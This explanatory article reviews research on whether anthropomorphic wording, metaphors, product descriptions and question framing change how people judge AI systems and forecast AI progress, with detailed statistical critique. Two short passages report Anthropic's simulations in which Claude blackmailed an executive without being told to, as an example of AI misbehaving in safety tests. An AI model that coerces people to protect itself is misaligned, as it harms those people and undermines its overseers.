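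The researchers used language models to score every answer for human-likeness, warmth and competence. An answer counted as human-like if "he" or "she" fit the sentence better than "it", as in "AI is a teacher". Over the period, human-like metaphors became 34% more common. The average warmth score rose by 41%, while the competence score fell by 8%. People compared AI more often to teachers, friends and assistants, and less often to computers and search engines.

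Part of the shift may reflect the products people had in mind, since chatbots were spreading quickly in those months and a chatbot resembles an assistant more than a search engine does. The scoring was also rough. "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" counted as warm, while an answer comparing AI to a friend who can't get up and leave counted as cold. Such errors may average out over thousands of answers, but the exact percentages deserve little weight.

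People who chose warm or competent metaphors tended to trust AI more. Human-like metaphors were also linked to higher trust, but less strongly. "Brain" and "god" were linked to higher trust and "thief" to much lower trust, so a human-like metaphor is not always flattering. Demographics and AI use explained 12% of the variation in trust, and adding the metaphors and their scores raised this to 21%.

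Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that these results cannot show whether the metaphors caused the trust. People may call a chatbot a friend because they already trust it. Or a third factor, such as good experiences with AI, may produce both the trust and the friendly metaphor.

People who call a chatbot an assistant can be more likely to trust it even when the metaphor has no effect on trust. Suppose a chatbot has worked well for 100 people and badly for another 100. In the first group, 40 people call it an assistant, and the share who trust it is 80% whether or not they use that word. In the second group, 10 people call it an assistant, and the share who trust it is 30% whether or not they use that word. Of the 50 people who say "assistant", 32 + 3 = 35 trust the chatbot, which is 70%. Of the other 150, 48 + 27 = 75 trust it, which is 50%, or 20 points lower.

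Cheng and colleagues adjusted for AI use, but they measured it by asking which of eight AI tools people had heard of or used. That reveals little about how well the tools had worked. The researchers suggest that "tool" may be a more accurate way to think of AI than "genie" or "god", a claim that does not depend on the survey. They also warn developers that figurative language may affect how people behave toward AI. Supporting that warning would take an experiment in which researchers choose the wording and assign it to people at random.

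### The case against "thinks" and "hallucinates"

Anthropomorphic language describes a machine as if it had human traits. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, review the objections to it before testing them. The linguist Emily Bender dislikes "hallucination", the usual term for a chatbot presenting false information as true, because it suggests that the system perceives things. The philosopher Adriana Placani treats anthropomorphism in AI as both hype and a fallacy. Critics fear that people who overestimate these systems will worry needlessly about their jobs, or accept their use in serious decisions, such as police identification of suspects.

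This argument combines the claim that the words are inaccurate with the claim that they change what people believe. Hou and colleagues point out that critics have largely assumed the second claim without testing it.

*From "AI" to probabilistic automation*, a 2024 study led by Nanna Inie and co-written by Bender, examined whether people trust AI products more when the descriptions use human-like language. According to Hou and colleagues' summary, the language made no difference to trust overall, though its effect may depend on the product and the wording. The result is more convincing because Bender had publicly argued that such language misleads people.

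Hou and colleagues asked about much more than trust, since descriptions of AI could also change other beliefs. A reader could become convinced that a system has a mind of its own, for example, and trust it less as a result.

### The same articles in two versions

Between January and May 2026, Hou and colleagues recruited Americans who had never taken a course on AI or earned a degree in computer science or a related field. Participants answered questions about AI, read seven or eight pages of articles, and then answered questions again. The researchers analyzed answers from 815 people who got at least seven of nine comprehension questions right.

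Of these, 718 read about either large language models (the systems behind chatbots) or recommendation systems (which suggest products and videos). The articles were real explainers, news features and company announcements that the researchers judged neutral about AI. For each technology, about half the readers got a human-like version and half got a machine-like one.

The researchers made the text more machine-like by replacing verbs that people mostly use for humans and by presenting AI as a tool that people use, instead of as the one acting. With these changes, "the program spots melanomas" would become something like "doctors use the program to flag melanomas". One group read that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the group given the machine-like text read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them".

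The two versions sometimes differed slightly in their facts. In one human-like passage, recommendation systems strongly influence what people buy, while in the machine-like version, companies use the systems to influence buyers, which makes it clearer who is responsible. If anything, this difference should have made it easier to find an effect on whom readers blame.

Hou and colleagues measured 13 outcomes. For three of them, participants ranked the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm, such as a restaurant chatbot giving a customer wrong information. Six covered whether AI would match or replace doctors, teachers, other experts and human company, and whether people would want it to. Another combined those six. The last three were fear of losing control of AI, confidence in safety testing, and views on whether AI is good or bad for society.

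The table shows how the group averages changed on three of these outcomes, all measured with five-point questions.

| Articles | AI is good for society | Confidence in safety testing | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | +0.13 | +0.18 | −0.29 |
| Language models, machine-like | +0.13 | +0.27 | −0.41 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | +0.10 | +0.16 | −0.75 |
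| Recommendation systems, machine-like | +0.05 | +0.13 | −0.69 |
| "Doomsday" articles | −0.40 | −0.32 | −0.14 |

For each technology, the effect of human-like wording is the change in one group minus the change in the other:

effect = (after − before, human-like) − (after − before, machine-like)

For language models and society, that is 0.13 − 0.13 = 0. The subtraction matters because the groups happened to differ before reading anything. Those assigned the human-like articles on language models already rated AI's effect on society 0.36 points more favorably than those assigned the machine-like ones. If participants had given ratings only after reading, this gap could have looked like an effect of the wording.

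When Hou and colleagues combined the data for both technologies, "no effect" fit the data 3.8 to 9.2 times better than "some effect" on 12 of the 13 outcomes, which researchers usually call moderate evidence. The result for the remaining outcome, whether AI will match human teachers, was inconclusive. When they analyzed the technologies separately, the results favored no effect on seven outcomes for language models and ten for recommendation systems. The rest were inconclusive by the usual Bayes factor threshold of 3. Articles that described language models in human-like terms also didn't lead people to use more human-like phrases when they described a chatbot conversation.

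These results are better evidence against a large effect than against a small one. To calculate a Bayes factor, researchers must specify how big an effect they have in mind. Hou and colleagues assumed that possible effects follow a bell curve centered on zero, with a standard deviation of one-eighth of the scale:

effect ~ N(0, τ²), where τ = 0.5 on a five-point question

Half a point would be a large effect for a change of wording. In the British experiment by Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, for example, an "AI" label on a news article lowered its perceived accuracy by only 0.16 points. When Hou and colleagues halved τ to allow for smaller effects, the number of separate results that clearly favored no effect dropped from 17 of 26 to 5 of 26. None clearly favored an effect, so the other 21 were inconclusive. The published figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.1 points either way for the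 combined result on society, so a small effect is still possible.

The contrast between the versions may also have been weaker than it looks. The comprehension test on language models referred to a "reasoning process" and compared a model's answers with those of PhD students, so even the machine-like group read some human-like language. About 89% of participants had used a chatbot, and they may have relied on that experience more than on the articles. Still, if words like "think" strongly distorted people's beliefs, reading seven or eight pages that used them should have had some detectable effect.

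### What the "Doomsday" articles changed

A finding of no effect means little if nothing could have changed people's answers in one sitting, so Hou and colleagues gave 97 other participants a "Doomsday" packet of articles on the dangers of AI. The packet contained excerpts from a paper on catastrophic risks by the Center for AI Safety, a *New York Times* article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail.

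After reading the packet, people thought worse of AI's effect on society (Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favor of a change) and had less confidence in safety testing (about 37). Their views on whether users or developers are responsible for harms, and on whether AI will replace human workers, barely changed. The other outcomes were inconclusive. Two of the 13 measures can therefore detect a change after one reading session, but it is unclear whether the others can.

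For this packet, Hou and colleagues compared the same people's answers before and after reading, rather than comparing separate groups. This can mislead, especially when the questions change. The questions about society were the same both times, but those about safety testing were different, and the second set might have drawn more pessimistic answers whatever people had read. However, readers of the neutral articles answered the same two sets of questions and became more confident in testing, so the fall in confidence among Doomsday readers probably came from what they read.

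The same check suggests that the Doomsday packet had an effect the researchers did not detect. They found the result for fear of losing control inconclusive. But the later questions were more extreme, including one on whether humans might be unable to turn advanced AI off, and agreement fell in all five groups, though least among Doomsday readers. The packet may have increased their fear while the more extreme questions lowered their scores. Hou and colleagues did not report a test of this comparison.

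Doomsday readers also used more human-like phrases when they described a chatbot conversation afterward. Hou and colleagues call the evidence for this strong, but the Bayes factor was 2.7, below their own threshold for moderate evidence.

They suggest that the substance of a text may matter more than its style. That is plausible, but the Doomsday packet differed from the others in both. It described dangers that the neutral articles left out, and used alarming language, including a comparison with nuclear weapons. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to describe the same dangers calmly to one group and alarmingly to another. It is also reasonable to think worse of safety testing after learning that models from several companies misbehaved in tests.

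### What remains of the critics' case

Hou and colleagues acknowledge that a single session cannot rule out an effect of repeated exposure. Their participants had probably seen human-like descriptions of AI for years, and if those had already shaped their views, a few more pages would change little. This objection is reasonable, but it makes the critics' claim harder to test because nearly all readers have already encountered such language.

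Critics worry most about vulnerable readers, including young children, elderly people, and people with illnesses or disabilities. We can learn little about these groups from Hou and colleagues' results, because every participant was an adult who had passed a reading test, and only 7% were over 60.

Some of this worry is about chatbots that present themselves as human-like, such as one that tells a lonely person it misses them. Reading an article that describes chatbots as human-like is a different situation. Describing a chatbot with a metaphor before people use it is a third situation, because they can then compare the description with their experience.

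The critics' strongest remaining argument is that such descriptions are inaccurate, whether or not they mislead anyone. A newspaper should correct a factual error even if no survey shows that it changed readers' opinions. Similarly, if "hallucinates" wrongly implies that a chatbot perceives things, a writer has a reason to choose a plainer phrase, such as "gives false information".

Rewriting articles in machine-like language may have made them harder to follow. Of the 200 people given the machine-like articles on language models, 38 failed the comprehension test, compared with 25 of the 200 given the human-like ones. This difference could be due to chance, and there was almost no difference for articles on recommendation systems.

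Machine-like wording is not always more accurate. Describing AI as a tool that someone uses suits a program that sorts photographs when a doctor asks it to, but suits Anthropic's blackmail simulations much less well. In one of them, the model Claude threatened to reveal an executive's affair, although nobody had told it to. Changing this to "Claude was used to threaten an executive" would remove the human-like agent but suggest that a person had ordered the threat.

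## Do first descriptions still matter once people have used the system?

First descriptions can still affect how people rate an AI system after they have used it, but experiments have found effects in opposite directions. In a 2026 experiment, people who read that their chatbot was a strong model apparently still thought more highly of it after working with it. In a 2020 experiment, people liked a chatbot better after using it if its makers had compared it to a toddler rather than a professional.

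*Conceptual Metaphors Impact Perceptions of Human-AI Collaboration* (Khadpe, Krishna and colleagues, 2020) compares two opposing theories, each of which fits one of these results. According to assimilation theory, people see roughly what they expect to see, so a flattering description raises later ratings. According to contrast theory, people judge the gap between what they expected and what they got, so a flattering description makes disappointment more likely.

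A simple formula covers both:

rating after use = x + w(e − x)

Here x is the rating someone would give with no prior expectation, e is the rating they expected to give, and w is how much the expectation shifts the rating. Suppose two dermatologists try the mole program for a week, and each would have rated it 5 out of 7 if nobody had described it to them. One expected to give it a 6 and the other a 4. If w is 0.3, their ratings move toward what they expected, to 5.3 and 4.7, which is called assimilation. If w is −0.3, their ratings move away from what they expected, to 4.7 and 5.3, which is called contrast. If w is zero, both give it a 5, and the description no longer affects their ratings.

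A positive w can be reasonable. A week with the program covers a limited number of moles, so a description based on thousands of test cases may still deserve some weight.

### Overselling and underselling the same models

Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026), in *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, gave each of 162 American online workers one of six language models. The six were a weak, a middling and a strong model from each of two families, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude. Participants first saw a product page with the model's name, its release year, and scores from 1 to 4 for reasoning, speed and creativity.

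The page often described a different model from the same family. Someone using GPT-3.5 might see the page for GPT-5, for example, or the reverse. People fell into three groups of 54, based on whether the model they used was worse than the page suggested (oversold), better (undersold) or the same (matched).

Everyone then did three tasks with the chatbot, spending at least five minutes on each. They tried to reproduce a target picture with an image generator, wrote a message applying for a job selling office furniture, and made up funny phrases to fit sets of letters, such as "Cats Request Tuna Weekends" for CRTW. The best entry in each task earned $10.

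Before the tasks, the oversold group rated the model's intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, the matched group at 5.33 and the undersold group at 4.79. The standard deviations for the oversold and undersold groups were 1.05 and 0.97, so the gap between them in Cohen's d is

d = (5.46 − 4.79) / √((1.05² + 0.97²) / 2) = 0.67 / 1.01 ≈ 0.66

which matches the published figure. The gap in expected usefulness and ease of use was smaller, at 4.21 versus 3.96 out of 5 (d = 0.43).

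Most of the gap in perceived intelligence came from underselling. The undersold group's ratings were 0.54 points below the matched group's, while the oversold group's were 0.13 points above. That second difference could easily be chance. The pages may also have mattered more than the experiment shows, because a third of each of the oversold and undersold groups saw the same page, the one for the middling model.

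According to one sentence in the paper, participants took the first survey before reading the product page, in which case the page could not have caused these differences. This is probably an error in the write-up, because randomly assigned groups that had not yet read different pages would show a gap in perceived intelligence this large less than once in a thousand experiments.

After the three tasks, the undersold group's ratings had risen, the oversold group's had fallen, and the matched group's had fallen slightly. Morabito and colleagues report that the gap narrowed but didn't close. They don't report the average ratings after use or a test of whether the remaining gap was larger than chance would produce, so it is unclear whether the descriptions kept most of their effect or only a little.

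Using real models complicates this further. Nobody can oversell the best model in a family or undersell the worst, so the oversold group had weaker models on average. If that group still gave higher ratings at the end, the description outweighed a real disadvantage. But some of the narrowing in the ratings gap may be due to the undersold group's better models rather than to the descriptions losing influence.

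### Did the descriptions change how people worked?

The groups also used the chatbots differently, mainly when making acronyms. Oversold participants sent more, shorter messages in quicker succession. Undersold participants sent fewer, longer messages and more often built on the chatbot's last answer ("keep the animal theme but make it funnier") instead of telling it to try again. Oversold participants also stuck closer to the chatbot's wording. On a similarity scale where 1 means an exact copy, their acronyms scored 0.32, compared with 0.17 in the undersold group and 0.15 in the matched group.

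Morabito and colleagues attribute these differences to the descriptions, but the models could also explain them. Someone with a weaker model gets duller acronyms and has more reason to keep asking for new ones. The differences in behavior were slight for images, modest for job messages and largest for acronyms, and the real model's effect on the quality of the results followed the same order. Separating the two explanations requires comparing people who used the same model after seeing different pages. This experiment had nine people for each pairing of model and page, too few to do that well.

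The quality of the finished work depended on the model people actually used, and a flattering product page did not help them get better work out of a weak chatbot. GPT-5 graded every entry, and the model's actual strength explained about 7% of the variation in overall scores, compared with about 1% for the description.

According to the paper, how much people's opinions of the chatbot changed had almost no correlation with the quality of their work (−0.01 for usefulness and 0.11 for intelligence). Opinions rose much more among people who said the chatbot had exceeded their expectations (0.47 and 0.50) and among those who had become more confident about doing the tasks with it (0.47 and 0.36).

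These comparisons put the quality scores at a disadvantage. The scores were noisy, which makes real relationships harder to detect. GPT-5's grades correlated at only 0.30 with those of human raters, who agreed with each other no better. The other two measures came from the same people who gave the opinions. Someone who says a chatbot exceeded their expectations, and then rates it higher than they had expected to, has nearly answered the same question twice.

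### How far to trust the numbers

Each pairing had only nine people, so its average intelligence rating has a margin of error of about 0.8 points either way, which is larger than the gap between the oversold and undersold groups. The experiment can compare its three main groups, but it cannot show, for example, whether overselling GPT-3.5 as GPT-5 works differently from overselling Claude 3 as Claude 4.

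Morabito and colleagues did not correct their p-values for the number of tests they ran. They argue that an effect found on two separate questionnaires is unlikely to be a fluke. The gap in perceived intelligence before use (p = 0.0009) would remain significant after any ordinary correction. The gap in expected usefulness (p = 0.029) would not remain significant even if corrected for only two tests. Undersold participants were also more likely to say the chatbot had met or exceeded their expectations on the acronym task (p = 0.013), but this result would not remain significant if corrected for the six tests reported alongside it.

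The models are also old. The newest, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, and the weakest were already outdated when the experiment ran. Many participants probably knew that GPT-3.5 was an early model, so its name may have put them off more than a slightly lower score on a current product would. But differences between recent models may be harder to notice in a job message or an acronym, so the description could have more influence. Only a new experiment could show which effect is larger.

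### A toddler that can book flights

Khadpe and colleagues got nearly the opposite result. They told participants that a travel-planning bot was modeled after a "trained professional travel assistant", a "shrewd travel executive", a "toddler" or an "inexperienced teenager", while a control group got no metaphor. In earlier ratings, people had judged the professional and the executive competent but not the toddler or the teenager, and had judged the professional and the toddler warmer than the other two.

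One of five customer-support workers played the bot in each conversation, searching a database of flights and hotels and answering in a neutral tone. The workers did not know which metaphor each participant had read, so every group got the same service on average. Participants had to plan a trip from Montreal to New York, Berlin or Paris. The researchers dropped 13 people who suspected they were talking to a human, which left 140. In a separate study, 80 other people each read one of the metaphors and, without using the bot, said whether they would want to try it.

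| Average rating, 1 to 5 | Toddler or teenager | Professional or executive |
|---|---|---|
| Expected usability, before use | 2.41 | 3.10 |
| Usability, after use | 4.02 | 3.58 |
| Intention to keep using it, after use | 4.25 | 3.42 |
| Willingness to cooperate with it, after use | 4.39 | 3.69 |
| Interest in trying it, among people who never used it | 1.50 | 2.95 |

Modest descriptions of the bot led to better ratings after use. The difference in intention to keep using it was about d = 0.7. Using the formula above, the usability ratings give w = (3.58 − 4.02) / (3.10 − 2.41) ≈ −0.64, a strong contrast effect.

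Khadpe and colleagues suggest that people forgive mistakes less readily in a system they expect to be competent. But usability ratings rose after use in both groups, by about half a point among people who had read about a professional and by 1.6 points in the other group. On average, then, even the first group found the system more usable than they had expected. Their smaller rise still fits contrast theory, but it suggests that they were less pleasantly surprised, not that they were disappointed.

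A further study with 120 people, about 20 per group, added three metaphors of intermediate competence. Intention to keep using the bot was 4.42 for the toddler, 3.55 for a "young student", 3.45 for a "recent graduate" and 3.35 for the professional. Only the toddler stood out clearly, and the differences among the other metaphors could be chance. Willingness to cooperate did not fall steadily as competence rose. It was 4.50 for the toddler but lowest, at 3.52, for a "middle schooler", the next least competent. One of the two cooperation questions was about how likely people would be to help the AI, and people may be more inclined to help a toddler. The case for contrast therefore depends heavily on one rather comical metaphor.

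Warmth had a different effect. Participants who read a warm metaphor were more willing to cooperate with the bot (4.23 versus 3.85), wrote more (101 words versus 82) and talked to it for about four minutes longer. This looks more like assimilation, but they did not rate the bot significantly warmer afterward or express a stronger intention to keep using it.

The drawback of describing a product as a toddler is that few people wanted to try it, as the last row of the table shows. Khadpe and colleagues suggest, but did not test, introducing a system as a professional and then lowering expectations once the conversation starts, perhaps by having it call itself a trainee.

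### Why the experiments point in different directions

The two experiments differ in too many ways for either to refute the other. One difference is how believable the descriptions were. Morabito and colleagues' product pages gave a model name and scores based on public rankings, which looked like evidence, so a user might reasonably still give those scores some weight after making three acronyms. The other experiment compared a travel bot to a toddler, which nobody would take literally, so participants had little reason to hold on to the comparison once the bot had found a hotel with a spa.

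The systems also performed differently. In the travel study, a trained human easily beat low expectations. The language models in the other study ranged from weak to strong, and the flattering descriptions went disproportionately to the weaker ones. It was also much easier to tell whether the travel bot had found a suitable flight than to judge how intelligent a chatbot is after it has helped with a joke. People may rely more on a description when their own experience is ambiguous. This is a plausible explanation, but neither experiment tested it.

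The researchers also asked different questions. "Would you keep using this?" prompts people to say whether they were pleased, so a pleasant surprise strongly affects their answer. When people are asked "How intelligent is it?", they have to make an estimate, and a product page is relevant to that.

Users whose ratings fall can still end up with a higher opinion of a product than users whose ratings rise. For example, an undersold user might go from 4.8 to 5.0 while an oversold user goes from 5.5 to 5.2. Morabito and colleagues warn companies that overselling may hurt satisfaction later, and the falling ratings fit that warning. But if the gap between the groups did not close, their oversold participants still ended up with the better opinion, so the experiment is weak evidence that modest marketing benefits companies.

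### Telling people that a chatbot cares

A description can also change what the chatbot does. In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and Maes, 2023), 310 people tried a chatbot meant to support their mental health. Some read that it had no motives, some that it was caring, and some that it was manipulative and would act nice to sell them a service. Half of each group talked to a chatbot built on the language model GPT-3, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

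According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of people who read that the chatbot was caring believed it, as did 79% of those who read that it had no motives, but only 44% of those who read that it was manipulative. People in the "caring" group also rated the chatbot as more effective at giving mental health advice.

This looks like assimilation, but the chatbot's replies differed between people. People who thought it was caring wrote to it more positively, so it replied more positively, and the difference grew as the conversation went on. The opposite happened with those who thought it was manipulative. Some of the difference in ratings may therefore come from real differences in how good the conversations were. In the travel study, by contrast, the workers kept a neutral tone, and an analysis of word categories found no significant differences between the conversations.

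Accounts of the ELIZA half of the study differ. MIT News reports that the effects were stronger with GPT-3, while Scientific American's *The Assumptions You Bring into Conversation with an AI Bot* reports that ELIZA users showed no effect. Either result would fit a feedback loop, since ELIZA's small set of rules makes it less able than GPT-3 to match a user's mood.

People may have doubted the warning because the chatbot behaved well, or because they tend to think well of AI. *AI enhances our performance* (2023) offers some support for the second explanation. In its experiment, people identified letters on a screen with the supposed help of an AI that did not exist. They expected to do well with it even when the researchers had told them it would make them worse, and a replication confirmed that the negative description did not lower expectations. Morabito and colleagues' product pages did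 lower expectations, perhaps because "this is an older model with lower scores" is easier to believe than "this AI will harm your performance".

### When only the expectation changes

In placebo studies, researchers tell participants that an AI is helping them when no AI exists. The quality of the help can't differ, so any difference in ratings must come from what people believe. The results are mixed. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) reports that people doing word puzzles rated their performance higher when they thought an AI was reading their webcam image and choosing puzzles to suit them, but they made about as many errors as people who didn't think they had this help.

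von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, found that the effect disappeared with use. They had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary computer mouse under three descriptions. In one it was just a mouse, in another a predictive AI smoothed its movements, and in the third an AI adjusted it using readings from a sensor under the student's left hand. The researchers even staged a small setup error to make the story convincing.

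Students expected to perform better with the two "AI" mice (5.57 and 5.64 out of 7, compared with 3.61 for the plain one). After using them, they reported no significant difference in workload or usability, and they clicked equally fast and accurately with all three. Usability was 83 out of 100 for the plain and predictive mice and 73 for the one with the sensor. The lower score may be due to chance, or to having to keep one hand on a fake sensor.

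A study of 28 people can easily miss a small effect, and in interviews many students still described the predictive mouse as "smoother" or "faster". Von Felten and colleagues suggest that the students' familiarity with computer mice may have kept the false claim from affecting their ratings. Someone trying an unfamiliar system, such as the mole program, has less experience to check a description against.

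### What this means for leaderboards

Some public rankings of AI models, such as Chatbot Arena, are based on users' votes. Morabito and colleagues used Chatbot Arena's rankings to set the reasoning and creativity scores on their product pages. They argue that such votes partly measure how well a company has managed expectations.

Even a small effect of reputation could change a ranking. Suppose 100 people compare two equally good models and can see their names. Ten vote for the more famous model because of its name, and the other 90 split evenly, so the famous model wins 55 to 45. On the Elo scale used in chess, that corresponds to a lead of 400 × log₁₀(55/45) ≈ 35 points. The lead could sustain itself, because a high rank raises the expectations of the next people who vote.

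Morabito and colleagues' participants used one model at a time and thought they knew which it was, whereas people in a blind leaderboard vote see two answers and learn the models' names only afterward. A product page therefore cannot sway the vote unless voters recognize a model from its style. The finding applies more directly to customer surveys, star ratings and workplace trials, where users know which product they are judging.

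Hiding the names would remove one source of error with little effort. Votes would still be an incomplete measure of quality, since people can prefer a worse answer because it is longer or sounds more confident. A hospital comparing two mole programs could also hide the brand names from its dermatologists, but it should count the missed melanomas too.

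## Do answers change when the same figure or question is reworded?

Rewording a question can move AI researchers' forecasts by decades. But in a hiring experiment, people followed an AI's advice about equally often whether it gave a candidate's chance of success or chance of failure. Such results are hard to interpret without checking whether the two wordings mean the same thing, because several pairs that look equivalent differ in meaning.

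### "98% accurate", "20 wrong" and "half the errors"

Suppose the makers of the mole program release a new version and test it on 1,000 photographs. It gets 980 right and 20 wrong. The old version got 40 of the same photographs wrong. The hospital's press officer could describe this result accurately in several ways.

| Statement | What a reader can work out from it | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
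| "98% accurate" | 2% wrong | Size of the test, old version's record |
| "2% wrong" | 98% accurate | Size of the test, old version's record |
| "20 wrong" | Neither rate | Size of the test, old version's record |
| "20 wrong out of 1,000" | 98% accurate, 2% wrong | Old version's record |
| "Half the errors of the old version" | Neither version's error rate | Both error rates, size of the test |
| "Errors fell from 4% to 2%" | Accuracy rose from 96% to 98%, errors halved | Size of the test |

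"98% accurate" and "2% wrong" are equivalent, but "20 wrong out of 1,000" also gives the size of the test. The size matters because a program that got 49 of 50 photographs right would also be 98% accurate, with much less certainty about its true error rate. By the usual 95% interval, 20 errors in 1,000 are consistent with a true error rate of about 1.3% to 3.1%, while one error in 50 is consistent with a rate of about 0.4% to 10.5%.

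"Half the errors" would also describe a drop from 400 errors to 200 per 1,000 moles, which would still leave the program wrong about one mole in five. So a reader who trusts the program more after reading "half the errors" than after reading "98% accurate" is responding to a different fact. But once readers know that the old version was 96% accurate, "accuracy rose by two percentage points" and "errors halved" describe the same change, though the second sounds far more impressive.

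None of these statements separates missed melanomas from false alarms. Suppose 30 of the 1,000 photographs show a melanoma. If the program's 20 errors are 2 missed melanomas and 18 false alarms, it catches 28 of the 30. If they are 15 missed melanomas and 5 false alarms, it catches only 15, but is still 98% accurate. A program that called every mole harmless would be 97% accurate.

### Advice worded as success or failure

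People might trust a program more when it is described as "98% accurate" than as "2% wrong", just as they preferred beef labeled "75% lean". The closest experiments on automated advice changed the wording of something other than the system's track record, so they are only indirect evidence.

In *Designing Human-AI Systems*, Sánchez Olszewski (2024) asked 750 people from the US and the UK to act as recruiters. Each participant looked at 15 business school graduates, five of them for practice, and decided whom to invite for an interview. They saw each graduate's grades, work experience and employability test score, along with a prediction from a statistical model that was right 83% of the time.

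One group read the AI's prediction in terms of success (for example, "80% probability of success"), another read it in terms of failure ("20% probability of failure"), and a third saw both numbers side by side. The wording did not significantly change how often people agreed with the AI (p = 0.31).

Sánchez Olszewski suggests that the other information about the graduates drew attention away from the wording. In older experiments that did find an effect, people had much less information. For example, they judged basketball players only by the percentage of shots made or missed, or funded research teams mainly on the success or failure rate of past projects. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not test it, because no group saw the prediction alone.

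The way Sánchez Olszewski measured agreement may also have hidden an effect. A participant agreed with the AI by inviting a candidate whose chance of success was at least 50%, or by rejecting one whose chance was lower. If the word "success" makes every candidate look better, participants will invite more strong candidates, which counts as agreement, and more weak ones, which counts as disagreement. Suppose the positive wording raises the invitation rate by 10 points for each of ten candidates, six of them above the 50% line and four below it:

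change in agreement = (0.6 × 10) − (0.4 × 10) = 2 points

If there were five candidates on each side of the line, agreement would not change. Counting invitations would have been a better test of whether the wording made candidates look better.

Attention was another problem, since only 360 of the 749 people in the analysis passed both attention checks. The pass rate was 55% among those who read about failure and 42% among those who read about success. Chance alone would produce differences this large among the three groups only about 1% of the time, so the wording may have affected how carefully people read. Limiting the analysis to careful readers therefore means the groups are no longer purely random. The result for all participants avoids that problem but includes many people who were not reading carefully.

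The experiment also varied the AI's identity. Some participants got advice from "Maya", who had a woman's photograph, while others got it from a robot called ZAX-D2 or a plain "AI". Sánchez Olszewski reports that agreement was about four percentage points lower with Maya than with the plain AI. This is weak evidence that a human face makes people less likely to agree with an AI, because the difference appeared only among participants who passed both attention checks and was significant only at the 10% level (p = 0.099), a looser standard than most researchers use.

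Two earlier studies that Sánchez Olszewski cites also mostly found that framing had no effect. In 1998, Brown and Jones found that people relied on a computerized decision aid to about the same extent whether they stood to gain an important client or lose one. In 2012, Huerta and colleagues found that the wording of an automated system's report affected Mexican participants' intention to investigate a possible fraud, but not American participants'. A hospital could not safely conclude from this research that "98% accurate" and "2% wrong" would have the same effect on its patients, who would have no grades or test scores to look at.

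### Two names for human-level AI

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, in which randomly chosen groups answered different versions of several questions. AI has advanced so much since then that their predicted dates are of little use now, but the survey is still a good test of whether expertise protects people from the effects of wording, because the respondents know the subject and many work with probabilities.

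One group estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, and another estimated the same for "full automation of labor".

| | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers" | "all occupations are fully automatable" |
| Respondents | 1,714 | 774 |
| 10% chance by | 2027 | 2037 |
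| 50% chance by | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation counted as fully automatable when unaided machines could do it better and more cheaply than people, the same standard as for tasks. Both definitions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption."

If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can presumably do all the tasks that make up any job. Full automation should then be feasible no later than high-level machine intelligence, so for any year t:

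P(full automation by t) ≥ P(high-level machine intelligence by t)

The researchers' answers put the two dates in the opposite order, 69 years apart. Different people answered each question, so no individual contradicted themselves. But the groups were random, so the difference must come from the questions.

The gap may not come from the two names, however. Only the question on machine intelligence told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question on full automation, respondents estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about such a job may well lead people to give a later date. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what caused the gap.

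They also suspected that some people ignored the instruction about feasibility and estimated when employers would adopt the machines. At least one later publication, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), makes the same mistake, describing full automation as an estimate that requires "not just capability but also economic deployment". If specialists writing about the survey can misread the question this way, some respondents probably did too. The 2116 date would then partly reflect expected adoption instead of feasibility, and misunderstanding would explain part of the gap.

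The gap has appeared in three surveys with nearly identical questions. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 survey, in which 352 researchers put high-level machine intelligence 45 years away and full automation 122 years away. The table gives the 50% dates that Grace and colleagues recalculated for the October 2025 journal version of their paper.

| Survey | High-level machine intelligence | Full automation of labor | Gap |
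|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

AI Impacts, the research project behind these surveys, ran another in 2024. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* gives its headline as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". This doesn't show whether the gap between the two dates persisted, because both could move closer to the present without moving closer to each other.

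AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* finds that the earlier dates, for machine intelligence, have been reported far more widely than the later dates for full automation. To prevent such selective reporting, it merges the answers to both questions into one estimate. This gives journalists a single number to quote but hides the disagreement between the two sets of answers, which may be the most informative thing about these forecasts.

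### Asking for a year or a probability

Grace and colleagues also ran a cleaner test that kept the event and its definition the same. Half the researchers estimated how many years it would take for the chance of the event to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of it happening within given periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. To combine the answers, the team fitted a curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves.

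The group asked how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 50% likely answered 17, while the group asked for the probability within a given number of years reached 50% at 34 years. Someone with settled views should give consistent answers to both questions. If a researcher thinks the chance will reach 50% in 17 years, she should put the chance within 20 years a little above 50%.

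If those answers had been published separately in October 2023, they would have read "experts expect human-level AI by 2040" or "experts expect human-level AI by 2057". The reported date, 2047, comes from giving both formats equal weight, and no group of researchers gave that answer. Equal weighting is reasonable when nobody knows which format is more accurate.

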